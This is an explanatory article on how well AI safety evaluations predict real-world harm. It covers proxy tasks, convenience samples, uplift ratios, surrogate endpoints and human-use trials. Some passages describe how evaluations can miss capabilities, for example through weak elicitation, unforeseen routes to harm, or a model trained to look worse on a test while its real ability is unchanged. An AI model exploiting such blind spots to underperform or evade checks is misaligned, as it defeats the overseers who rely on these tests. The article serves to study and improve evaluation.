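# How well AI safety evaluations predict real-world behaviour when they use proxy tasks, convenience samples, rating scales and partial workflows

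## What are safety evaluations meant to predict?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do harm or help a person do it. Most current evaluations test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents built from them. Agents carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Evaluators question a model, set it a task or watch people work with it, and score the result. The harms they test for include weapons, computer intrusion, fraud, and systems that act outside their instructions.

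A safety evaluation should predict a real-world action or outcome, called the target behaviour. For example, a developer may want to know whether a stranger will use the model to break into a hospital's network, or whether an agent will keep to its instructions on a customer's machines.

Developers now rely on these predictions, most clearly when deciding whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Developers also publish policies that tie safeguards to test results. OpenAI, for example, has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help beyond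 what they could find without the models.

Lawmakers have since written safety evaluations into law. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Recital 114*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, applies this duty particularly before a model first goes on the market. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists risk-assessment results and third-party evaluations among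 the contents of the public report. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that would go further by making independent testing mandatory and allowing regulators to block a release.

Evaluators can seldom test the target behaviour itself. They are not allowed to ask volunteers to carry out an attack, and real attackers do not volunteer for studies. Testing harmless behaviour can also cost too much, because experts' time is expensive and real projects last for months. In addition, a test that informs a release decision has to take place before the release, when there is no public use to observe. Evaluators therefore test something else and infer the target behaviour from the results.

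### Four substitutions

Suppose a company fears that its new chatbot will help people with no criminal experience defraud pensioners by email. It recruits 200 university students and randomly assigns 100 to use the chatbot and ordinary web search, and 100 to use web search only. Each student has an hour to write an email persuading a stranger to sign up for a free museum tour. Three raters, who do not know which students had the chatbot, score each email from 1 to 10 for persuasiveness, and an average of 7 or more is a pass. Thirty students pass with the chatbot and ten pass without it.

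The trial contains all four of the substitutions that recur in safety evaluations:

- A proxy task replaces the real task: students write an invitation to a museum tour instead of a fraudulent request for money.
- A convenience sample replaces the relevant people: students, who are easy to reach, take the place of would-be fraudsters.
- A rating replaces an outcome: the company counts points for persuasiveness instead of money lost.
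- A partial workflow replaces the whole operation: students write one email, whereas a fraudster must also find victims, keep up the deception and collect the money.

Real trials look much like this one. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of people working with language models, seven of which addressed worst-case misuse. The researchers who ran the studies recruited participants mainly by convenience, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

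Social science experiments have the same limits, which aren't a sign of carelessness. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) observe in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* that almost every experiment uses a convenient sample, one version of a treatment and a few of the possible measures, yet readers want to learn about other people and places. The trouble in AI safety is that the gap between what is tested and what readers want to know about is often large, and evaluators rarely get to check it.

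### Participants, raters and systems in use

In the invented trial, the students are participants, who perform the task and whose performance the chatbot may change. The three judges are raters, who score other people's work, a job that a language model can also do. Studies using people in either role may be called "human evaluation", which invites confusion. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that most safety evaluations involving people use them as raters. Google, for instance, had domain experts assess how accurately its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts could judge the quality of the answers, but a study would need participants to find out how much a reader could do with them.

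CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related distinction in its explainer on safety evaluations, between tests of a model's outputs and tests of the model's effect on users or other systems. The standard test of outputs alone is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with set grading criteria. To measure effects on users, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. CSET also counts red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards, as a test of real-world effect. But Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually stop once harmful text appears, before anyone has found out what a user could do with it.

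Developers and authorities can also observe a system after release, through usage records, incident reports or crime statistics. In the email case, the company would look for frauds that victims or banks had traced to its chatbot. This evidence is the closest to the target behaviour, but it arrives after the release decision and usually lacks a comparison group. If email fraud rose in the year after release, the cause might be the chatbot or a new list of addresses that criminals had obtained.

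Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a trial test the AI working alone, as well as people alone and people with AI. If the chatbot passed 45% of the time without a student, it would have done better than the students who used it, even though their 30% pass rate was triple that of students without it. The 30% would then underestimate how often fully automated fraud could succeed.

### What makes a conclusion valid

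How much harm a substitution does depends on the conclusion someone draws from the results. Much of the vocabulary social scientists use for this problem goes back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal validity, which concerns whether a treatment made a difference in the experiment at hand, from external validity, which concerns the other populations, settings, treatments and measures to which the effect extends. They warned that features that strengthen one may weaken the other. Later versions of the scheme added construct validity, which concerns what the measures, people and settings in a study represent, and statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the data establish a relationship and how strong it is. Shadish and colleagues insist that validity is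 a property of the inferences drawn from a study, never of its design.

Internal validity in the email trial concerns whether the chatbot caused the twenty extra passes. Random allocation supports the claim that it did, because only chance could make the groups differ at the start. But students in the search-only group might secretly use another chatbot on their phones, discouraged students might drop out of one group more than the other, or the provider might update the model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists all of these among the threats to such trials. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group can rarely get the drug. Such cheating would normally shrink the measured effect, so the trial would understate the danger.

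Construct validity is about whether a measure captures what its name claims. The company wants to call its score "ability to defraud", but raters may be rewarding smooth prose, which chatbots produce a lot of and which may have little to do with whether a pensioner hands over money. The score also leaves out a fraudster's nerve, patience and access to a bank account. The 2002 version of the scheme applies to people as well as measures, so describing the students as "novice criminals" is also a construct claim that needs defending.

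To claim external validity, the company would have to argue that the gain also holds for experienced fraudsters, in other languages, over a month instead of an hour, or with next year's chatbot.

Predictive validity comes instead from psychological testing, where an aptitude test is valid if applicants' scores match their later performance at work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as a form of criterion validity, the agreement of a score with an outside standard. To establish it here, someone would have to put ten chatbots through the email trial, wait until the public had used them all for a year, and compare the trial results with the losses that banks had traced to each. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) puts predictive validity at the forefront for AI evaluation and safety, on the grounds that prediction is the purpose. It is also the hardest kind of validity to establish,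 because a developer who takes a bad result seriously, and holds the model back or adds safeguards, removes the outcome against which anyone could have checked the test.

The same terms apply to tests without human participants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers all the relevant aspects of a construct) to evaluations of properties such as a model's situational awareness.

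The four substitutions don't affect internal validity, so good experimental technique can't fix the problems they cause. The company could randomise perfectly, keep every phone out of the room and establish beyond reasonable doubt only that its chatbot helps students to write museum invitations. Proxy tasks, ratings and partial workflows mostly threaten construct validity. Convenience samples threaten external validity, and also construct validity if the write-up overstates who the participants were.

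### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift is the change in what people achieve with an AI system compared with what they achieve without it. It can be zero or negative. According to the guidelines for randomised trials, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors, while OpenAI rarely uses the word and has used it to mean a change between versions of a model. Uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. Vaccaro and colleagues give that group web search and other common tools, because any chatbot would look powerful compared with having no tools at all.

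Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio U = HAI / H as the main measure, where H is the performance of people alone and HAI is their performance with the AI. The alternative is the difference, D = HAI − H. In the email trial, U is 30% / 10% = 3 and D is 20 percentage points. Either figure can mislead on its own, as a few invented success rates show.

| Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
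|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 20 |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 60 points | 600 |
| 50% | 52% | 1.04 | 2 points | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | no finite value | 2 points | 20 |

The difference between two success rates, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the number of added successes, which is useful for estimating total harm. Rises from 1% to 3% and from 30% to 90% are both threefold, but the second adds thirty times as many successes for the same number of attempts. The ratio shows how many times more common success has become. Rises from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 52% both add two percentage points, but only the first makes a rare achievement three times as common.

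The choice also changes what a trial predicts for other people. Suppose real would-be fraudsters would pass 1% of the time unaided, compared with 10% for the students. If the chatbot triples the success rate, the fraudsters would pass 3% of the time with its help. If it adds 20 percentage points, they would pass 21% of the time. For practised writers who start at 40%, adding gives 60%, but tripling gives an impossible 120%. One trial on one population cannot show which rule holds, if either does.

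If the baseline is zero, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as infinite uplift and as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This is a sensible warning, but a small sample can trigger it. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. One success among 1,000 assisted people would also raise the same flag as 900, so evaluators have to report the raw counts with it. If nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio is undefined, while the difference in success rates is zero.

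Ratios of subjective quality scores are probably not comparable with ratios of accuracy or speed, because quality scores have no natural zero. If average persuasiveness rises from 3 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is 2. If the same scale is relabelled 0 to 9, the averages become 2 and 5 and the ratio becomes 2.5, though the emails have not changed. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless hold that ratios remain comparable across all three kinds of measure. The published ratios for biological tasks in their review run from 0.94, in a study with 15 teams, to 2.5, in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4. All of them compare scores, so a ratio of 2.5 does not mean that people were two and a half times as likely to succeed.

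## When can a proxy task support a conclusion about the real one?

If the students in the email trial had gained nothing from the chatbot, the company might have inferred that fraudsters would gain nothing either, and released it. Since the students did gain, the company might infer that the chatbot makes fraud easier, and hold it back. Each inference requires a different relationship between writing museum invitations and defrauding pensioners.

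Failing a harmless proxy task shows that a chatbot is safe only if any chatbot that fails the proxy would also fail at the dangerous task. If fraudsters can succeed with clumsy emails, by sending a million of them or following up by telephone, then a chatbot that fails a test of persuasive writing could still help them commit fraud.

The company can conclude that a chatbot is dangerous from its success on the harmless proxy task only if most people who can do that task could also do the dangerous one. Writing a good invitation may not meet this condition as a proxy for fraud, because many people who can write one couldn't commit a fraud successfully.

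Few proxy tasks are both necessary and sufficient for the real one. Writing a grammatical sentence is close to necessary for email fraud but far from sufficient. Talking a consenting volunteer out of play money over several weeks would be close to sufficient, but it isn't necessary, because a chatbot could defraud people in other ways. Easy proxies are therefore better for ruling out danger when a model fails them, and demanding, realistic proxies are better for showing danger when a model passes.

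### Failure as evidence of safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how developers use the argument from failure. According to the paper, developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. They restrict the model if it succeeds and treat it as safe to deploy if it does badly.

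Using a proxy task to rule out a dangerous capability depends on what Barnett and Thiergart call proxy task validity, which means that a system that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the more complex dangerous task. The conclusion does not hold if there is even one route to the dangerous task that the evaluators did not foresee. A proxy may be necessary for one route and irrelevant to another, so evaluators have to know all the routes and test something necessary for each.

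Barnett and Thiergart think developers could defend the assumption that causing harm requires the skill the proxy tests in cases of human misuse, provided evaluators understand the possible routes to harm as well as attackers do. They don't see how anyone could defend it for AI systems acting on their own, which might exploit a weakness in a way no human would, without that skill.

Failure on a proxy task can still be evidence, though not proof, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably arrive in a predictable order. For example, a model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, so failure at basic programming is good evidence that it can't do the harder task. Failure at a task almost as hard as the dangerous one is weaker evidence, because the model might still succeed at the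 dangerous task by a slightly different route.

Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. Developers look for "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. The ability to do the proxy task must be necessary for the precursor, and the precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability. The precursor must also appear early enough for evaluators to notice it in time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the precursor and the dangerous ability could appear together if a third factor produced both.

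They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development where they are inadequate. A regulator could adopt the disclosure rule without the halt, and readers of a safety report would still learn which routes the developer had considered.

### Success as a lower bound

A model can also fail a well-chosen proxy task that it could have completed with better elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, by showing that it can do at least a given task, but never upper bounds.

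The main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have understated its success rate by a factor of 14 to 20.

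Barnett and Thiergart soften the claim for misuse, where evaluators only need to get more out of the model than any attacker could, not find the limit of what it can do. They might manage this if they can use versions without safety training, or retrain the model for the dangerous task, while attackers can't. They lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. So a thorough evaluation might reasonably rule out that the model would help amateurs, but it would provide much less evidence about whether it would help a well-funded state.

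The lower bound also applies only to the task that the model completed. Barnett and Thiergart note that a score of 60% on a standard set of security questions predicts about 60% on further questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from the set. They stress that real-world performance may be higher than test performance. It may also be lower. If a chatbot writes persuasive museum invitations 45% of the time, that does not show it can defraud anyone. A lower bound on the proxy is a lower bound on the target behaviour only if success on the proxy is sufficient for the target behaviour.

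### How much a wrong proxy costs

In practice, success on a proxy task is seldom strictly necessary or sufficient for success on the real one, so evaluators need to know how often the proxy gives the wrong result. Suppose they test 100 AI systems, 20 of which can carry out a dangerous task. The proxy flags 18 of those 20, but also 24 of the 80 that cannot.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
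| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The chance that a system is dangerous is 20% before the test and 3.4% once the evaluators clear it (2 of 58), so clearance is informative. A flag is much less conclusive. The evaluators flag 18 of the 20 dangerous systems, but they also flag 24 safe ones, so only 43% of the 42 flagged systems are dangerous.

Now suppose the proxy misses 8 of the 20 dangerous systems instead of 2, because they can do the dangerous task by a route the evaluators did not foresee. The evaluators now clear 64 systems, of which 8 are dangerous, so the chance that a cleared system is dangerous rises from 3.4% to 12.5%. But the evaluators see only six fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement.

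A cleared system is also more likely to be dangerous when dangerous systems are more common. Suppose the original proxy still catches 90% of dangerous systems and flags 30% of harmless ones, but half of the 100 systems are now dangerous. The evaluators clear 40 systems, of which 5 are dangerous. That is again 12.5%, this time without any change in the test. A proxy that gave reasonable assurance about weak models may therefore give poor assurance about stronger ones.

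In practice nobody can fill in such a table, because it requires knowing which systems are dangerous by some means other than the proxy.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long used proxies too. Waiting for patients to die or recover is slow and expensive, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as cholesterol or tumour size. Fleming and DeMets state in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a treatment's effects on the surrogate must reliably predict its effects on the clinical outcome. It isn't enough that patients with worse surrogate readings tend to have worse outcomes.

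The standard warning about proxies is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. After checking that the drugs suppressed the beats in a group of patients, researchers randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs improved the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls such a reversal the "surrogate paradox".

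An AI developer could make the same mistake with a safeguard. Suppose models that score highly on a harmless hacking test also tend to be good at real hacking, and a developer trains a model to do worse on the test. The correlation across models doesn't show that the trained model has become worse at real hacking, since the training may have changed only how it answers that kind of question.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that would rule out such failures. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives it in terms of rates over time. A simpler version uses Z for the treatment a person receives, S for the surrogate result and Y for the true outcome:

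Pr(Y | S, Z) = Pr(Y | S)

The surrogate must help predict the outcome. Once the surrogate result is known, learning which treatment the person received should not change the prediction.

In the email trial, Z is access to the chatbot, S is the email's score and Y is a successful fraud. The criterion then requires that, among students whose emails score 7, those with the chatbot and those without it are equally likely to defraud someone. Those with the chatbot could be less likely to succeed, because a student who scores 7 unaided has a skill they can still use when the victim telephones, and a student who relied on the chatbot may not. They could also be more likely to succeed, because the chatbot may help them find victims and answer their questions, which the score for one email doesn't measure.

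*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. It also describes a later requirement called causal necessity, which holds that a treatment can change the outcome only if it has changed the surrogate. The chatbot would meet this requirement if it could make fraud easier only by improving the emails. If it could also make fraud easier by an unforeseen route, it would violate causal necessity, and the emails would be an unreliable proxy for the same reason.

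But the heart researchers could eventually count deaths, which showed them that the surrogate was misleading. Nobody can run the matching trial with real attacks. Drugs also stay the same after a trial, while developers update models and users connect them to new tools. Even with a fixed drug, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues, doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions. AI evaluators routinely have to extend results from one model to its successor. Attackers might also look for ways around a test, a problem the heart trials didn't have. The medical warning about correlation applies fully to AI, but most medical methods for validating a surrogate need outcome data that AI evaluators don't have.

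### Placing tasks in a common space

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose proxies without measuring the dangerous task every time. Experts would rate each task on a common list of features, and a formula would turn the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Their example list has 18 features: four for the thinking involved, six for fields of knowledge, four for resources and four for risk, such as how easily others would detect the activity.

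Researchers would first check that a proxy predicts results on other tasks within a set range of similarity before extending its results to tasks outside that range. The suggested minimum is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the predictions account for more than a quarter of the variation in outcomes in data the researchers did not use to make them.

An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, but the appendix sets a much lower threshold: a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, or an R² of about 0.06. The table shows what each threshold would mean in practice, assuming both kinds of uplift follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A "high-uplift" task is one where the real uplift is above the median.

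| Bar | Correlation | Variation left unexplained | High-uplift tasks that the proxy ranks below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues' appendix | 0.25 | 94% | 42% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues' main text | 0.5 | 75% | 33% |
| Much stricter bar | 0.95 | 10% | 10% |

A proxy that only just met the higher of the two suggested thresholds would still place a third of the high-uplift tasks in the lower half. This may be good enough for deciding which tasks to study next, but it is far too weak for declaring a model safe, especially when one missed task could be catastrophic. Vaccaro and colleagues base the lower threshold on standards for behavioural science, where a modest correlation can be an interesting finding about people in general, whereas a release decision concerns one model.

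Evaluators could not check whether a proxy for a forbidden task met even these standards, because validation requires them to measure uplift on the target task itself and compare it with uplift on the proxy. They can make this comparison for pairs of permitted tasks and assume that the same relationship holds for forbidden ones, but forbidden tasks differ systematically from permitted ones. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves warn that findings about benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones, where people hide their methods and the concern is the most determined user rather than the average one.

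In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues pair a harmless biological design task with a dangerous planning task, give them a similarity of 0.78, and calculate an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. They say they assumed the coefficients behind the 88% for illustration, so real values are still needed. With the same coefficients, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being a valid pair. The example's ratings for the two tasks also differ most on the risk features, which are the reason a proxy is needed.

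In some fields, evaluators can extrapolate less by making the proxy task more like the real one. A cyber evaluation can come close to the target behaviour because the owner of a computer network can authorise an attack on it. In biology, evaluators can't test the harmful behaviour itself, but laboratory work with harmless materials comes closer to it than a written test does.

### Estimating validity from benchmark scores

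Researchers who have scores for many models on many tests can at least check whether results on some tests predict results on others. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) did this with scores for 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. Kearns treats each score as the result of a few underlying capabilities plus error specific to the test. He also accounts for the effect of a model's size on its capabilities, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

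Kearns left out each set of puzzles in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 sets. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the missing set to work out how those capabilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), so the thesis doesn't establish that the new method predicts better.

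The error varied widely between tasks, which can't be seen from the averages. It was 0.082 for questions about a table of penguin data and 5.879, about 70 times as much, for a set called Temporal sequences. A safety evaluator who relied on the average would not know which of these two tasks the dangerous one was more like.

Kearns also found that a conventional analysis that left out model size attributed 72% of the variation shared between tests to a single factor, which partly tracked size. Scores on a proxy and a dangerous task could therefore correlate across a hundred models only because larger models are better at both, and the proxy would then be of little help in distinguishing two models of the same size. Kearns acknowledges that none of the 19 tests measured safety, and a similar study of dangerous tasks would again need the scores that nobody can collect.

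### What benchmark designers do in practice

Most published benchmarks have had much less scrutiny than this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the articles, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

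The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and 8.1% of them measure alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Most articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions of targets such as "harmlessness". Evaluators can't show that a task is necessary for harm if they disagree about what counts as harm. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately.

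Bean and colleagues give an example of a misleading proxy. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers, which are hard for language models. The questions cover the subject the benchmark is meant to test, so checking their subject matter wouldn't reveal this problem.

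Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only risks that the designers already knew about, with triggers fixed in advance. Just two were designed to find kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen, although unforeseen routes most easily defeat an argument from failure. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass or fail rate, so a rude reply and a usable weapon design each count as one failure. The review also found that 68% tested a single exchange, whereas people can question a chatbot for hours.

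Yu and colleagues describe many of these benchmarks as a "proxy of a proxy", because designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a score. AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine closely, is better grounded than most because its designers took its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. The model under test answers each prompt once, a second model grades the answer, and the final score is the percentage of refusals. The designers checked the grader against human judgement and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). That agreement supports the grading, but it doesn't show whether the prompts resemble what criminals ask or whether a refusal stops them.

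Small losses at each stage in a chain of proxies add up. If neighbouring stages correlate at 0.8, and each stage depends only on the one before it, the correlation across three links is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Three fairly good proxies in a row would therefore only just meet Vaccaro and colleagues' higher bar. Yu and colleagues add that even a score that moves in the right direction may not move in proportion to the harm, so halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

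Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, and adding a safety margin as engineers do. This makes sense for the range of possible failures, since any benchmark will leave some out. But the rate isn't a lower bound on how often failures occur, because benchmarks often consist of hostile prompts that are rare in ordinary use. Yu and colleagues' own calculations combine failure rates with estimates of how common such prompts are, and they find that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the implied risk. Suppose a model fails on 10% of hostile prompts, and one conversation in 10,000 contains one such prompt. The model would then fail in one conversation in 100,000, or 10,000 times over a billion conversations, plus any failures of a kind that the benchmark doesn't include.

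## Do written test scores carry over to people using the model?

A benchmark score usually comes from giving a model the full text of each question and marking its answer, with no user involved. A safety report may then cite a high score as evidence that a person with the model could do what the questions describe. But that person can go wrong at several steps and miss an answer the model could give.

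The user has to ask a question that leads to the answer and supply the facts the model needs, which means knowing which facts matter. The user then has to notice if the model is wrong, or believe it and act on its answer if it is right. Benchmark designers do the first two steps themselves by writing the question and including the relevant facts, and their tests don't cover the last two.

Giving a chatbot the relevant medical facts takes skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a ready-written medical case and what a patient tells a chatbot. Doctors close this gap by questioning the patient. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of them.

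### The same questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the accuracy of models alone, people alone and people using a model on 396 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The main study had 650 paid online workers, who could write to the chatbot however they liked. Some used OpenAI's GPT-4o and others used Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta.

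When a model working alone had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, its accuracy differed from its users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting it answer freely, as a chatbot would, cut the difference to 10 points. Evaluators could therefore remove about half of the error without recruiting participants, but the rest is harder to remove. Across questions, the correlation between the model's free answers and its users' answers was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if users had been as accurate as the model on each question.

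The gap between the models was also larger on the benchmark than among people using them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among people who first tried the question themselves. An evaluator who sees a new model score much higher than its predecessor could therefore greatly overestimate how much users' abilities will change.

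Only 34% of conversations resembled benchmark testing, with the user copying the question almost word for word, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that its users got wrong. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a necessary number. These shares are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

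The chatbots still helped. People who first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a model and abandoned 10% of their right ones.

### The Oxford medical trial

Chatbots did not help people make medical decisions in a larger trial led by the same Oxford researcher as the review of 445 benchmark articles. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios. Each scenario described a health problem someone might have at home and included details of the person's life and medical history that might not matter.

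Participants chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named any one of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

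The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later ran the trial again with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| | Models alone | Simulated users with models | Real users with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 34% of chatbot users named a relevant condition, just under half of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care. Uplift was therefore negative for naming conditions and close to zero for choosing care, although the models had named a relevant condition almost every time on their own.

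The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people use the model. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that listed five possible conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. On the level of care, which had a single right answer, the gap was about 12 points rather than 60.

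### Where the exchange broke down

The transcripts show that information was lost both from participants to the models and from the models to participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations in full and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

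Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Relevant conditions appeared in about two-thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of the final answers, so participants kept a correct suggestion at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

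A much smaller study also suggests that laypeople struggle to recognise a poor medical answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably.

The chatbots were also at fault. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

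Neither of the simpler tests that Bean and colleagues tried would have predicted these failures. In one, they scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

The simulated patients succeeded more often than real users, and their results varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real users' success, so an evaluator could not have used them to predict which scenarios people would struggle with.

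Chang and colleagues had more success with simulation. Their simulated users also did too well at first, and the simulated users' accuracy on each question correlated at about 0.4 with that of real users. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation to about 0.64 on new questions from the same benchmark. But this required running the human study first, and a simulator trained on school mathematics might not predict how people would behave on a dangerous task.

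### Do newer models close the gap?

The Oxford trial used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance because newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that users will necessarily benefit. The most relevant studies of 2026 systems test something different.

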